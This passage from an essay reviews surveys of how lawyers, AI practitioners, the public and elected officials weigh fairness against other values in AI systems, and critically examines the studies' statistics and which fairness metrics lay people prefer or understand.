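The paper concludes that fairness is relatively more important to lawmakers. It suggests that fairness is a social, non-technical term that practitioners may not know how to interpret technically.

The counts don't support this conclusion. Based on the group sizes reported in the paper, 72% of lawyers (21 of 29) and 75% of practitioners (39 of 52) endorsed fairness, so practitioners endorsed it slightly more often.

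The reported group sizes, 29 lawyers and 52 practitioners, add up to 81, but the survey had 99 respondents. The paper also says that 77.8% of respondents endorsed transparency, which is 77 out of 99, made up of 25 lawyers and 52 practitioners. So 52 is probably the number of practitioners who endorsed transparency, printed by mistake as the size of the whole group. If there were really 70 practitioners, only 56% of them endorsed fairness, 17 percentage points fewer than the lawyers. But the lawyers would then have endorsed every one of the 21 principles more often, by 15 points on average. They seem to have been readier to agree with everything, and the gap for fairness is close to the average.

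The ranks make the survey look more precise than it is. Tied principles share a rank and the next rank is not skipped, so fairness came "fifth" among lawyers even though eleven principles did better. If ranks were skipped after ties, fairness would be joint 12th of 21 among lawyers and joint 18th among practitioners. Two more endorsements from practitioners would have lifted it from joint 18th to joint 11th.

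The suggested explanation also fits the other principles badly. Justice is no more technical than fairness, yet it ranked higher among practitioners than among lawyers. Practitioners put sustainability second and human dignity third, and both groups put explainability, a fairly technical idea, last. Both groups also put transparency first, although the paper describes transparency as giving people explanations they can understand. Because two such similar ideas ended up at opposite ends of the list, the choice of word probably affects the rankings a lot.

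### What the correlation shows

To compare the two rankings as a whole, Khan and colleagues used Spearman's rank correlation. It is 1 when two rankings are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and around 0 when they are unrelated. Without ties, the formula is

r = 1 − 6 × (sum of d²) ÷ (n × (n² − 1))

where n is the number of items and d is the difference between an item's two ranks. Suppose two people rank three values and disagree only about which is first and which is second. The differences are 1, 1 and 0, so the sum of d² is 2 and r is 1 − 12 ÷ 24 = 0.5.

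The paper reports a correlation of 0.819 between the two groups' rankings of the 21 principles, although its printed counts give about 0.80. The two groups therefore ranked the principles in a similar order. The paper gives the p-value as 0.000 after rounding, which means that a correlation at least this strong would be very unlikely to occur by chance if the rankings were unrelated. This is evidence that the groups agree.

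The paper nevertheless cites the same p-value as a sign of "significant differences" between the groups, with fairness as the example, which reads the p-value backwards. The correlation also pools all 21 principles, so its p-value can't be used to detect disagreement about any one of them. The obvious way to check fairness is to compare the two shares directly. If lawyers and practitioners in general felt the same about fairness, random samples of 29 and 70 would show a gap this large about one time in eight. With 52 practitioners, the gap is small enough to be easily explained by chance.

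A second test in the paper compares the average rank in each group (4.38 and 4.62) and shows no significant difference. This is also weak evidence that the groups agree, because each group ranked the same 21 principles, and the averages would be close even if the groups had put them in very different orders.

The survey is more informative about obstacles to fairness. 82% of respondents said that "extra constraints", which include company politics, missing information and interference from management, had a major or catastrophic effect on fairness. That fits the interviews by Boufaied and colleagues, in which most participants left fairness out of the decision when it competed with something else. Respondents worried less about people interpreting principles differently, and 44% thought this had at most a moderate effect on fairness.

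### Selecting fairness and rating it

Jakesch and colleagues asked about the same values in three ways, and the answers about fairness seem to contradict each other. They recruited most of the practitioners they surveyed through an open call on Twitter and the rest through mailing lists at a large technology company.

Participants first selected the five most important of the 12 values. Among the public, 76% selected safety, more than any other value, and over 60% selected each of performance, privacy and accountability. These four made up more than half of the public's choices, so an average of at most about 30% of the public selected each of the other eight values, including fairness. Practitioners spread their choices more widely. They selected fairness, inclusiveness, dignity and solidarity more often than the public did, and safety and performance less often.

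Participants next rated how important seven of the values were for four systems, on a five-point scale. One system rejected loan applications for a bank, one adjusted patients' treatment at a clinic, one chose advertisements and one recommended films. Practitioners rated fairness slightly lower than the public did. The gap was 0.057 after adjusting for the type of system and for respondents' demographics, politics and experience. The scores seem to run from 0 to 1, so this is about a quarter of a point on the five-point scale.

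Both results can be true because practitioners rated nearly every value lower than the public did, including accountability (by 0.10), transparency (0.09) and privacy (0.08). Selecting five values shows only which values a person ranks above the others. A practitioner who rates fairness 4 and most other values 3 will select fairness, while a member of the public who rates everything 5 may well leave it out. Anyone could therefore cite the study as evidence either that practitioners care more about fairness than the public does or that they care less.

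The type of system affected ratings more than the respondent's profession did. Ratings of fairness were 0.18 lower for film recommendations than for loans, about three times the gap between practitioners and the public. When a survey question is about the importance of fairness "in AI", each respondent has to imagine a system, and people who imagine different systems may seem to disagree about values.

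Women and black respondents rated fairness and most of the other values higher than other respondents did. Women made up 52% of the public sample but 40% of the practitioners, and black respondents made up 15% and 2.2%. Jakesch and colleagues estimate that these two differences explain about 15% of the practitioners' lower ratings of values in general.

### When fairness conflicts with something else

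In the last task, participants decided what developers should do when two values conflict. In one example, developers realise that treating all people equally may make the system's predictions less accurate, and participants chose whether they should prioritise fairness or performance. The researchers randomised the order of the two values so that neither gained from appearing first.

The choice between fairness and performance produced the most disagreement. The public split almost evenly, while practitioners leaned more towards fairness, but this difference was not statistically significant once the analysis controlled for politics and the other background factors. It isn't clear whether crowdworkers cared more or less about performance than the public, because the paper's text and its regression table contradict each other. Preferences again depended on the system. With all groups combined,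 more people put performance first for the clinic and the film service, and more put fairness first for the bank and the advertisements.

Fairness was less popular when it conflicted with privacy. Participants read that treating everyone equally might require developers to collect more sensitive data, and most people in every group chose privacy. Many might therefore object to the exception in the EU's AI Act that lets companies use such data to correct bias, although participants answered without being told who would see the data or when the company would delete them.

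The questions also don't specify how much of one value a person must give up to get more of the other. For the hiring tool in the worked example, raising the impact ratio from 0.53 to 0.80 would lower overall accuracy from 86.5% to 84.5% in the best case. Someone who chose performance in the survey might accept that 2-point loss, while someone who chose fairness might refuse a 20-point loss. Conjoint surveys, which present people with options that have stated amounts of each value, can measure how much of one value people would give up for the other.

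### Politics, discrimination and the definition of fairness

Political leaning was a fairly consistent predictor of answers about fairness. Liberals were 10% more likely than conservatives to select fairness among their top five values, and 15.5% more likely to put it ahead of performance. Among practitioners, 52% described themselves as liberal-leaning, compared with 26% of the public. According to Jakesch and colleagues, this political gap explains about 27% of the difference between the two groups' views of fairness. The rest could come from training, or from which practitioners answer a call on Twitter about responsible AI.

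Experience of discrimination affected people's answers less than the researchers had expected. People who reported such experience were more likely than others to put fairness ahead of privacy. But they did not rate fairness as more important than others did, and they were no more likely to put fairness ahead of performance.

One possible reason is the definition that participants read. It began "A fair AI system treats all people equally", and added that such a system doesn't reinforce biases or stereotypes and works equally well for everyone, whatever their race, gender, sexual orientation or ability. Somebody who thinks that past discrimination justifies extra help for a disadvantaged group might not recognise this as fairness. Jakesch and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't ask participants how they understood the values, so the study can't confirm this explanation.

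The definition also combines several norms that can conflict. The hiring tool works equally well for both groups in that their error rates match, but some people would say its low selection rate for group B reinforces a stereotype about who is good at the job.

### Experts and the public in later surveys

Pew's survey found that experts and the public were equally concerned about bias, though they disagreed about most other things. McClain and colleagues questioned 5,410 US adults in August 2024, and 1,013 AI experts between August and October. The experts had written or presented work at one of 21 AI conferences. Of the experts, 56% expected AI to have a positive effect on the country over the next 20 years, compared with 17% of the public. The table shows how many people in each group were extremely or very concerned about four possible problems.

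| Concern | Public | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| People getting inaccurate information from AI | 66% | 70% |
| Less connection between people | 57% | 37% |
| Job loss | 56% | 25% |
| Bias in decisions made by AI | 55% | 55% |

Bias is last of the four for the public but second for the experts, so a ranking would again suggest that experts care more about it. The experts may also be unusually interested in the subject, because some of the conferences were about ethics and identity. People can also mean different things by "bias". A conservative who thinks chatbots favour liberals and a black applicant who distrusts hiring software could both say they are very concerned.

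Pew also asked whose views AI designers take into account. Of the experts, 75% said designers consider men's perspectives at least somewhat well, and 44% said this of women's. Around four in ten members of the public said they didn't know.

Concern about bias looks much weaker when people have to name a single worry. In *What are AI researchers worried about?*, O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) asked researchers "What one thing most worries you about AI?" and let them answer in their own words. Only 4.5% mentioned bias. More mentioned malicious use (10.6%), misinformation (8.8%) and the effect on jobs (7.1%). Women were twice as likely as men to name bias (8% versus 4%).

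These figures are compatible with Pew's, because someone can be very worried about bias but slightly more worried about something else, and an open question records only the greater worry. The way the researchers sorted the answers also matters, since they put inequality (3.8%) in a separate category. When asked directly, almost all respondents agreed that regulators should consider how AI affects different groups.

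The same study compared researchers' answers with those of the British public, taken from a separate 2023 poll. From a list of possible harms, both groups most often chose disinformation, the use of data without consent and cybercrime. The comparison is rough because the 4,260 researchers worked in 92 countries and the poll covered only the UK. The researchers answered in the summer of 2024. O'Donovan and colleagues had invited almost 100,000 people who had written AI papers, and fewer than one in ten responded.

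### What elected officials were asked

A few surveys have reached lawmakers, but the questions were more about AI regulation than about values. *Local US officials' views on the impacts and governance of AI* (Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) reports a survey of 1,028 elected officials from counties, towns and cities, about half surveyed in 2022 and the rest in 2023. Each official received a random selection of the questions.

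When asked how AI would affect bias and discrimination in their community, 21% of the officials surveyed said they didn't know and another 28% gave a neutral answer. They were more definite about regulation. Most supported rules to ensure that AI systems are "safe, robust, and fair" (72%) and checks for bias in hiring software (52%).

The 72% is hard to interpret because the question combined three values, and an official who cared only about safety would probably have agreed. The 52% is more informative about fairness in practice because that question was about a specific duty for one kind of software. But even this question didn't mention a metric or a threshold, so an official could support audits without knowing what result should count as a failure.

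For *How New Issues Become Polarized*, Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff emailed 7,355 state legislators in December 2021 and received answers from 129 offices, a response rate of about 2%. Many of the questions came from a survey of the public by O'Shaughnessy and colleagues. Asked to choose between two statements, 73% of respondents chose the one that called AI's social and ethical risks a major concern over the one that said these risks would be fairly easy to address. Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers (76% and 70%). The researchers didn't ask legislators to rank fairness against other values or to define it.

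Their agreement became weaker when bills dealt with racial bias in particular. Jacobson and colleagues followed debates in three states:

- In Idaho in 2019, supporters of a bill on software that assesses defendants before trial first argued that such software could let in racial bias. Opponents disputed this, and the sponsor turned to transparency instead. Legislators removed a requirement to show that the software was free from bias, and the bill passed unanimously.
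- Illinois passed a law with support from both parties in 2019 that required employers to tell applicants when AI would assess their video interviews. In 2021, a proposal to make some employers report applicants' race and ethnicity drew opposition from a small group of Republicans.
- Colorado's 2021 bill on discrimination by insurers' algorithms passed on a party-line vote. A bill on facial recognition the next year, in which racial bias was one of several issues, won some Republican support.

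Legislators in Idaho also disagreed about whether anyone could feasibly check that a tool was free from bias. The doubt was reasonable, because a tester would first have needed to know which fairness metric to apply. The COMPAS risk score, for example, met predictive parity, but its false positive rates differed widely between black and white defendants.

These cases suggest that politicians agree more easily on ethics in general than on racial fairness. But the bills also differed in other ways, and five are too few to isolate the effect of racial fairness. The second Illinois proposal put a new reporting duty on employers, which some legislators saw as a burden on small businesses. In Colorado, ten insurance associations opposed the insurance bill or asked for major changes to it, while six academics testified for the facial recognition bill. Both surveys of officials were also done before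 the federal government retreated from disparate impact, which may have made the subject more partisan.

### Testing for a shared view

Two values can receive similar totals in a survey without being endorsed by the same people. In the survey by Khan and colleagues, 21 of the 29 lawyers endorsed fairness and 21 endorsed freedom, but the number who endorsed both could be anywhere from 13 to 21.

Cultural consensus analysis, which the anthropologist A. Kimball Romney and co-authors introduced in 1986, is a method for finding a shared view in the pattern of individual answers. It resembles marking an exam without an answer key. Suppose everyone in a population draws on one set of shared beliefs, which some people know better than others. If one person's answers have a correlation of 0.9 with the shared view and another's have a correlation of 0.6, their answers should correlate with each other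 at about 0.9 × 0.6 = 0.54. Researchers can work backwards from the correlations between all pairs of people to estimate the shared view. If no single set of answers can explain the correlations, the population probably holds more than one view.

*Exploring Public Opinion on Responsible AI* (Gürkan and Suchow, 2024) applied a version of this method to 2,105 US adults' answers to 62 questions, collected in September 2021. This version doesn't fix the number of views beforehand. It found four groups of 1,217, 504, 218 and 166 people, the largest being about 58% of the sample. Age, gender and location only weakly predicted a person's group.

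The questions covered 18 possible harms of AI, including racial and gender bias. Of these harms, the groups disagreed most about reduced personal interaction. Across all 62 questions, they disagreed most about whether it is responsible to use AI to automate manufacturing jobs. Three of the four groups were strongly concerned about a lack of transparency in AI's decisions, the closest the study came to finding a common view of responsible AI.

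The four groups may not represent four different sets of values, because the model may have sorted people partly by their general attitude to AI. Gürkan and Suchow placed each group's answers on a scale from 0 (most negative) to 1 (most positive) and listed the most divisive item from each of five sets of questions. On all five items, the group of 218 scored between 0.01 and 0.04, and the group of 166 scored between 0.89 and 0.97. It seems that people in the first group dislike AI in general and people in the second like it, or that both groups prefer the ends of any scale.

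The survey also asked only how concerning racial and gender bias would be. Two people could both answer "very concerning" even if one objects to unequal selection rates and the other to any use of race in a decision. Researchers would have to ask how people define bias to detect that disagreement.

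## Surveys that make people trade one value against another

People who rate values one at a time tend to call nearly all of them important, because they can want a tool to be fair, private and accurate without having to choose. Such answers are of little use to an engineer who must give up some of one value to get more of another. Jakesch and colleagues got further by asking what developers should do when two values conflict. Other researchers have people judge whole systems, or every possible pair of values, and calculate from the answers how much each value matters to them.

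### Conjoint analysis

Market researchers use conjoint analysis to find out how much buyers care about one feature compared with another, such as battery life and price. They show people complete products with different combinations of features, and estimate the value of each feature from people's ratings or choices.

Kieslich, Keller and Starke (2021), in *AI-Ethics by Design*, applied the method to software that looks for tax fraud. The 1,099 respondents, from a German online panel, each read a short description of the software and of seven principles it might satisfy. Fairness meant that the software doesn't systematically disadvantage any person or group. Another principle was "no human supervision", which the researchers included because people might consider a machine less biased than a tax official.

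A system can satisfy or violate each of seven principles, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible versions. That is too many to ask one person to rate, so the researchers used a fractional design, a small selection in which the principles vary independently. Respondents saw eight versions in random order, with a green tick or a red cross beside each principle, and rated each version from 1 to 7. The average ratings below are derived from the study's results for groups of respondents.

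| Version | Principles satisfied | Average rating |
|---|---|---|
| A | Explainability, fairness, security | 2.89 |
| B | Explainability, accountability, no human supervision | 2.68 |
| C | Security, accuracy, no human supervision | 2.61 |
| D | All seven | 5.30 |
| E | Fairness, privacy, no human supervision | 2.64 |
| F | Explainability, accuracy, privacy | 2.87 |
| G | Security, accountability, privacy | 3.11 |
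| H | Fairness, accountability, accuracy | 3.09 |

The four versions that satisfy fairness (A, D, E and H) have an average rating of 3.48, and the other four average 2.82. In each group, two versions satisfy each of the other principles, so the effects of those principles cancel out and the difference, 0.66, is the weight of fairness. Kieslich and colleagues used regression to calculate such weights for each respondent, then averaged them.

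Accountability, meaning that the tax authority takes full responsibility for false accusations, had the highest weight (0.80). Fairness, privacy and security tied for second at 0.66, followed by accuracy (0.64), explainability (0.57) and no human supervision (0.32). Accountability has 19% of the total weight and fairness 15%. The top six weights are so close that a developer could hardly justify dropping any of those principles on this evidence.

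The calculation assumes that a principle adds the same amount to the rating whatever else the system does. The study can't test this assumption because it estimates eight numbers (seven weights and a starting value) from eight ratings, so the fit is always perfect. Every version except D satisfied exactly three principles. Nobody rated a system that satisfied five or six, although a developer is more likely to choose among those.

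This matters most for the surprising result that people prefer a system without human supervision. Three of the four versions without supervision (B, C and E) got the three lowest ratings, so the positive weight depends on the fourth, D. Respondents may have liked D because it had a tick in every row. They never saw a version that satisfied the other six principles and also had a human in charge.

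### Opposed groups behind one average

Kieslich and colleagues also used a clustering algorithm to sort respondents with similar weights into five groups. The weights in the table come from each group's average ratings.

| Group | Share of respondents | Weight of fairness | Weight of no human supervision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethically Concerned | 31% | 1.05 | 1.05 |
| Indifferent | 24% | 0.18 | 0.40 |
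| Safety Concerned | 15% | 0.34 | 0.15 |
| Fairness Concerned | 15% | 1.67 | 0.08 |
| Human in the Loop | 14% | −0.12 | −1.03 |

The average weight of 0.32 for no human supervision describes hardly anyone. The Human in the Loop group gave version D, which satisfies everything, the lowest rating of the eight versions (2.82). The survey was supposed to make people trade one principle against another, but the largest group, the Ethically Concerned, more or less refused. They gave version D 6.34 and every other version about 2. Adding up their weights would predict a rating of −1.1 for a system that satisfied nothing, which is impossible on a scale that starts at 1.

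The Fairness Concerned were the youngest group on average and trusted AI the most, so people who insist on fairness aren't necessarily hostile to it.

The boundaries between groups are partly a matter of convenience. A statistical check suggested either five or eleven groups, and the researchers chose five because they were easier to interpret. They had also removed 104 people who gave all eight versions the same rating. Some may have clicked without reading, but if none of them minded which version the authority used, counting them would raise the Indifferent from 24% to 31% of respondents.

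### Pairwise comparison

It is easier for respondents to compare two values at a time. Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the usual model for such data in 1952. It gives each value a strength, s, and assumes that

P(i chosen over j) = s of i ÷ (s of i + s of j)

where P is a probability. If people choose fairness over accuracy 60 times in 100, the estimated strength of fairness is 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 times that of accuracy. Suppose they also choose accuracy over transparency two times in three, which makes accuracy twice as strong as transparency. Fairness is then three times as strong as transparency, and people should choose it three times in four. Real answers rarely fit together this neatly, so software looks for the strengths that make the observed choices most probable. Only the ratios matter, and researchers can scale the strengths to add up to 1.

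In *AI Sensing and Intervention in Higher Education* (2026), Han, Ma and colleagues used the model with 132 university students in Australia. The students watched videos of teaching software that offered a hint or called a teacher when a student seemed to be struggling. In most of the videos, the software tracked students' gaze or read emotions from their faces. The researchers then described six ethical concepts as problems and paired each problem with every other, making 15 pairs. For each pair, students chose the problem that concerned them more.

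| Concept | Times chosen | Strength |
|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | 515 | 0.39 |
| Privacy | 462 | 0.27 |
| Transparency | 269 | 0.09 |
| Benefit to learning | 261 | 0.09 |
| Accuracy | 248 | 0.08 |
| Fairness | 240 | 0.08 |

The model gives a student an 83% probability (0.39 ÷ 0.47) of choosing autonomy over fairness. The paper treats the 0.39 itself as autonomy's probability of winning and concludes that no single concern completely overshadows the rest. But each concept appeared in 660 comparisons, and autonomy won 78% of its own.

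Fairness's last place is less certain. Fairness was chosen only eight fewer times than accuracy, and the printed totals add up to 1,995, although there were only 1,980 comparisons.

Fairness may also rank low here because most students disliked being watched, and someone who wants to avoid a system has little reason to worry about whether it treats people equally. Han and colleagues suggest a similar explanation and warn that a low rank doesn't make fairness unimportant.

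Some of the students' worries about fairness may also have counted towards other concepts. In open-ended answers, 32 of them asked whether the software would cope with disabilities, cultural differences or different ways of learning. One autistic student expected to attract unnecessary attention because of unusual facial expressions and little eye contact. An engineer could test for this with a fairness metric that compares false alarms across groups. But in the pairwise task, the same student might reasonably have chosen accuracy, which the survey described as correctly determining when students need help.

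Bradley–Terry strengths can also hide disagreement between groups. If half the students always chose privacy over fairness and the other half always chose fairness over privacy, the two values would come out equally strong, just as they would if every student had tossed a coin.

### What people say and what they choose

People may weigh a value differently when asked about it directly than when choosing between options. In *When Feasibility of Fairness Audits Relies on Willingness to Share Data*, He, Jahangirirad and colleagues (2026) measured both. They analysed answers from 795 job seekers in Europe about sharing sensitive data, such as their ethnicity, to help check hiring software for bias.

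The proposed data-sharing schemes differed in seven features, including payment, privacy protection and the objective the data would serve. The survey used 300 of the 864 possible schemes. Each person chose five times between two schemes and "none of these", and later ranked the seven features directly.

To get the implied importance of a feature, the researchers estimated how much each of its options attracted people, then took the gap between the most and least attractive options. They divided that gap by the sum of the gaps for all seven features. The table compares four features.

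| Feature | Stated importance | Implied importance |
|---|---|---|
| Payment | 7.8% | 23.6% |
| Fairness objective | 12.0% | 19.2% |
| Privacy protection | 19.1% | 15.1% |
| Type of data collected | 17.6% | 10.8% |

People ranked payment as the least important feature, but it had the most influence when they chose between schemes. He and colleagues suggest that people choose by intuition but rank more deliberately, and that specific information about privacy protection lets them think about benefits instead.

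The options in the survey may explain much of the difference. Every scheme at least anonymised and encrypted the data, which people found fairly acceptable (76 on a scale from 0 to 100). Stronger protection raised the rating to 86. Payment made a bigger difference, raising the rating from 40 with no payment to 80 with a $5 gift card. Someone could care a lot about privacy and still choose between two well-protected schemes based on a $5 payment. If one scheme had published applicants' names, privacy would probably have mattered far more. Another possible reason is that the respondents came from Prolific, a website where people answer surveys for money.

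The 19.2% for the fairness objective doesn't measure support for fairness, because someone who always chose schemes for finding the most qualified candidates adds as much to it as someone who always chose equal treatment of groups. Selecting the most qualified was one of the objective's three options, and people found it more acceptable than treating demographic groups similarly or treating similar individuals similarly.

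Job seekers were also more willing to share data when the scheme collected more of it. Acceptance was 67 for demographic data alone and 75 when the scheme added hiring decisions and qualifications, which a tester needs to check equal opportunity. In the survey by Jakesch and colleagues, most people put privacy ahead of fairness when fairness required more sensitive data. But the job seekers had first seen how their data could reveal bias and how the scheme would protect it. People may see less conflict between the two values when they have that information.

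### How the application and the wording change the weights

People can rank the same ethical principle differently depending on what the AI is used for. *User-driven prioritization of ethical principles for artificial intelligence systems* (Fernholz, Ermakova and colleagues, 2024) used best–worst scaling, in which people see a few statements at a time and pick the most and least important. The 225 respondents in Germany, over half of them students, each considered one of four applications. Fairness came third of 11 statements for hiring, predictive policing and hospital robots, but sixth for self-driving cars. Privacy came fourth for hiring and eighth for policing. Each application had only 46 to 69 respondents, so a difference of one or two places means little.

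How a statement is worded matters at least as much. Fernholz and colleagues included four statements about transparency, which ranked fifth, sixth, ninth and last. The one ranked fifth was about tracing errors, and the one ranked last was about telling users that a system uses AI. A survey with only one of these statements could have put transparency in the middle of the list or at the bottom, depending on which one it used.

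A weight for fairness also doesn't show which metric people have in mind. In the tax study, a system that "systematically disadvantages" nobody could be one that flags the same share of each group or one that wrongly accuses the same share of honest taxpayers in each group, and the weight of 0.66 could apply to either.

That study also can't help anyone set a threshold, because a red cross beside fairness could mean a slight disadvantage or a huge one. Conjoint surveys can include amounts, as the data-sharing survey did for payment. To do this for the hiring tool, researchers would first have to explain impact ratios to people who have never heard of them.

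### A vote or a reason to explain

Petersen (2021), in *Ethical guidelines for the use of artificial intelligence and value conflict challenges*, asks what decision-makers should do when values such as accuracy, privacy and non-discrimination clash. One simple answer seems to be to add up the survey weights for each possible system and build the one with the highest total.

This would treat the survey as a vote, and fairness is poorly suited to a vote because rules against discrimination protect people whom a majority might be content to ignore. If tax software wrongly flagged members of a small minority, most respondents would lose nothing by giving fairness a low weight. Under discrimination law, an employer can't defend an impact ratio of 0.53 by showing that most applicants care more about accuracy.

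Kieslich and colleagues want public opinion to complement other perspectives, not dominate them. But they also suggest that operators emphasise different principles to different audiences, for example equal treatment to students and human responsibility to job seekers, while developers still attend to every principle. A company could easily tailor its message without attending to every principle, and people would then accept the system more readily although nothing about it had improved.

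Ignoring the surveys leaves the choice to managers and clients who may never hear from the people affected. A better use of the results is to make those in charge give reasons. A university that wanted to install gaze tracking would have to explain to its students why they couldn't opt out. If it said that the software helps them learn, they could ask for the evidence. A tax authority that planned to do without human supervision would have to answer the 14% who rated the version with every tick the worst of the eight, not just cite the positive average.

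## Which fairness metric the public prefers

Some researchers have directly asked lay people to choose between definitions of fairness, and the most popular choice varies from study to study. Demographic parity won easily in one experiment but lost to other metrics in a later one. In a third, people preferred a rule that doesn't compare groups at all. The studies showed participants very different materials, and many participants misunderstood the options.

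### Predicting crime and skin cancer

Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, inferred how people define fairness by having them make a series of choices. They recruited 100 people for each of two scenarios through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. Software predicted which defendants would reoffend in one scenario and who would develop skin cancer in the other.

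Each question showed ten invented people, colour-coded by race and gender. It also showed what happened to each person and what two equally accurate algorithms had predicted. Participants picked the algorithm they considered more discriminatory and explained their choice.

A simplified example shows how such a choice reveals a person's definition of fairness. Three of five black defendants and one of five white defendants reoffend. Algorithm 1 flags two people from each group, but it misses one black reoffender and wrongly flags one white defendant. Algorithm 2 catches all four reoffenders but wrongly flags one person from each group, so it flags four black defendants and two white ones. Someone who wants demographic parity will call Algorithm 2 more discriminatory, while someone who wants the same share of reoffenders missed in each group will say this of Algorithm 1, because it misses a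 third of the black reoffenders and none of the white ones.

After each answer, a program updated the probability that the participant was following each of four definitions: demographic parity, equal overall error rates, equal false negative rates, or an equal share of mistakes among the people flagged (equivalent to predictive parity). It then chose the next question, out of 9,262, to best separate the definitions. In simulations, this method took about 20 questions, compared with at least 600 when the questions were asked in random order.

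The program matched 80% of participants to demographic parity in the crime scenario and 73% in the cancer scenario. It matched no more than 4% to any other definition, and could not confidently match the remaining participants to any of the four. Srivastava and colleagues had predicted that people would care about error rates for crime and equal accuracy for cancer. Liberals and conservatives gave similar answers in the crime scenario (80% and 74% matched demographic parity).

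I doubt that 73% of people would want demographic parity in skin cancer diagnosis if someone explained what it meant. Participants had read that people with a certain skin tone might be more likely to develop skin cancer. A tool that satisfied demographic parity would still have to diagnose the same share of every group, so it would miss cancers in the high-risk group or send healthy people for treatment. Participants may have compared only how many figures of each colour the algorithm had flagged, which is the quickest thing to see. One typical explanation, "It expected only black females to reoffend", leaves out whether those women did reoffend.

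A second version of the task showed people the calculated gaps under all four definitions. Demographic parity still matched the answers of 17 of 20 people for crime, but only 9 of 20 for cancer. The paper describes both results as a majority, although 9 of 20 is less than half.

The four definitions also did not include equal false positive rates, which were central to the COMPAS dispute. A separate run included them but dropped demographic parity, and most participants in that run matched none of the definitions. The experiment therefore never directly compared equal false positive rates with demographic parity.

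### Dividing a loan

In *How Do Fairness Definitions Fare?*, Saxena, Huang and colleagues (2019) asked US participants to judge loan decisions about two individuals rather than groups. Each applicant wants a $50,000 loan, but the loan officer has only $50,000 to lend. Participants saw the applicants' repayment rates and rated the fairness of three decisions from 1 to 9: giving all the money to the applicant with the higher repayment rate, splitting it equally, and dividing it in proportion to the repayment rates.

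The paper calls the proportional rule "calibrated fairness", which is unrelated to statistical calibration. The table shows what the rule gives each applicant.

| Repayment rates | Better applicant | Worse applicant |
|---|---|---|
| 55% and 50% | $26,190 | $23,810 |
| 70% and 40% | $31,818 | $18,182 |
| 90% and 10% | $45,000 | $5,000 |
| 100% and 20% | $41,667 | $8,333 |

Each participant saw one pair of rates. In the first study, 200 participants preferred the proportional split to the equal split for all four pairs, but preferred it to giving everything to the better applicant only for the first two. The 1,800 participants in the second study also saw the applicants' races, one black and one white. They preferred the proportional split to giving everything to one person for every pair, and to the equal split for every pair except 55% and 50%, where the two splits differ by only $1,190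 per person.

Some people may have chosen the proportional split because it always lies between the other two options, and people who are unsure often pick the middle. It would also be hard to apply to hiring, because an employer can't give someone part of an interview.

Race made some difference. For the two pairs with the widest gaps, participants rated giving everything to the better applicant as fairer than an equal split, but only when the better applicant was black. Saxena and colleagues see this as some support for affirmative action. The evidence is indirect, because it rests on a difference being statistically significant in one case and not in the other. If the effect is real, none of the definitions they tested describes these participants, since all of them treat race as irrelevant once the repayment rates are known.

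The two experiments don't contradict each other, since they had no option in common. Somebody could want equal rates between groups and proportional shares between individuals. A single norm could even explain both results, though neither study tested this. For example, people may think unequal treatment needs a reason the decision-maker could have known at the time. A decision-maker can know a borrower's repayment rate, but not whether a defendant will reoffend.

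### How well people understand the metrics

A stated preference for a metric means little if the person has misunderstood it. In *Measuring Non-Expert Comprehension of Machine Learning Fairness Metrics*, Saha, Schumann and colleagues (2020) presented metrics as rules that a decision-maker must follow, then asked nine questions about what each rule allowed. One question was whether a hiring rule always lets the manager send offers only to the most qualified applicants.

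In the first survey, 147 people read about demographic parity and answered an average of 6.2 of the nine questions correctly. In the second, 349 people each read one of four hiring rules: demographic parity, equal false negative rates, equal false positive rates or equalized odds. The average score was 53% after the researchers removed questions that didn't measure understanding reliably. Seven of the original nine questions had only two possible answers, so guessing on all nine would give an average score of about 45%.

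Equal false negative rates were the hardest to understand, with scores 11 percentage points below those for demographic parity. This rule is equal opportunity stated negatively, and several participants couldn't see why an employer would turn away qualified people at all. "Select the same share of qualified men and qualified women" might have been easier to understand, but the survey didn't include that wording. People with a bachelor's degree scored 14 points higher than people who hadn't finished high school.

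People were also poor judges of their own understanding. In the second survey, their confidence was unrelated to their scores. In the first, 57 of 146 people admitted they had answered at least partly from their own ideas of a correct decision. They averaged 4.8 out of 9, while people who applied only the rule averaged 7.1. If someone who answers this way says she supports demographic parity, she may actually support her own idea of a correct decision.

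People may also support a rule more when they misunderstand it. In the first survey, people who disagreed with demographic parity averaged 7.0 on comprehension, and people who agreed with it averaged 5.5. The second survey found the same pattern across all four rules, but the correlation between liking a rule and understanding it was very weak, at −0.11. Saha and colleagues suggest that people who understand a rule also see its trade-offs.

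### Metric choices in four countries

Sasaki, Tokuno and colleagues (2024) surveyed 1,000 people in each of China, France, Japan and the United States. Participants chose a fairness metric for hiring, for a student art prize and for employee awards. They could choose demographic parity, equal opportunity, equalized odds, "quantitative parity" (selecting the same number of people from each group, however many apply) or a rule of their own.

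The researchers excluded everyone who got fewer than four of eight comprehension questions right, which removed 62% of the sample.

| Country | Passed (of 1,000) | Most popular metric |
|---|---|---|
| China | 512 | Equalized odds, though it varied by scenario |
| France | 241 | Quantitative parity |
| Japan | 496 | Equal opportunity |
| United States | 284 | Equal opportunity |

Country influenced the choice of metric more than gender or religion did. Sasaki and colleagues suggest that French participants may have preferred quantitative parity because French employment policies aim for balanced numbers. They also note that it is the easiest metric to understand and that it came first on the list, so careless respondents could have picked it. French participants hardly distinguished between the metrics when they rated each one separately, which makes these last two explanations more plausible.

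The comprehension test was also easy to pass by luck. Each question had four options, so about 11% of people who guessed every answer would pass. If everyone who failed in France was guessing, then roughly 100 of the 241 who passed were probably guessing too.

The English questionnaire printed with the paper has a worse problem. It describes demographic parity using the wording for quantitative parity, making "the number of selected people equal", although the example beside it shows equal proportions. If participants saw this version, some could have voted for one of these metrics when they meant the other.

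Still, between 30% of participants (in the United States) and 40% (in Japan) chose the same metric in all three scenarios, compared with the 4% expected if they had picked at random from the five options. Some may have preferred that metric, and others may have kept clicking the same button. Participants also rated most of the metrics as acceptable, so making them choose one probably exaggerates how much they disagree.

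Sasaki and colleagues cite two smaller studies in which participants favored equalized odds, one with 258 people in Germany on recruitment and one with 12 people in the United States on predicting child maltreatment.

### Criteria that people write themselves

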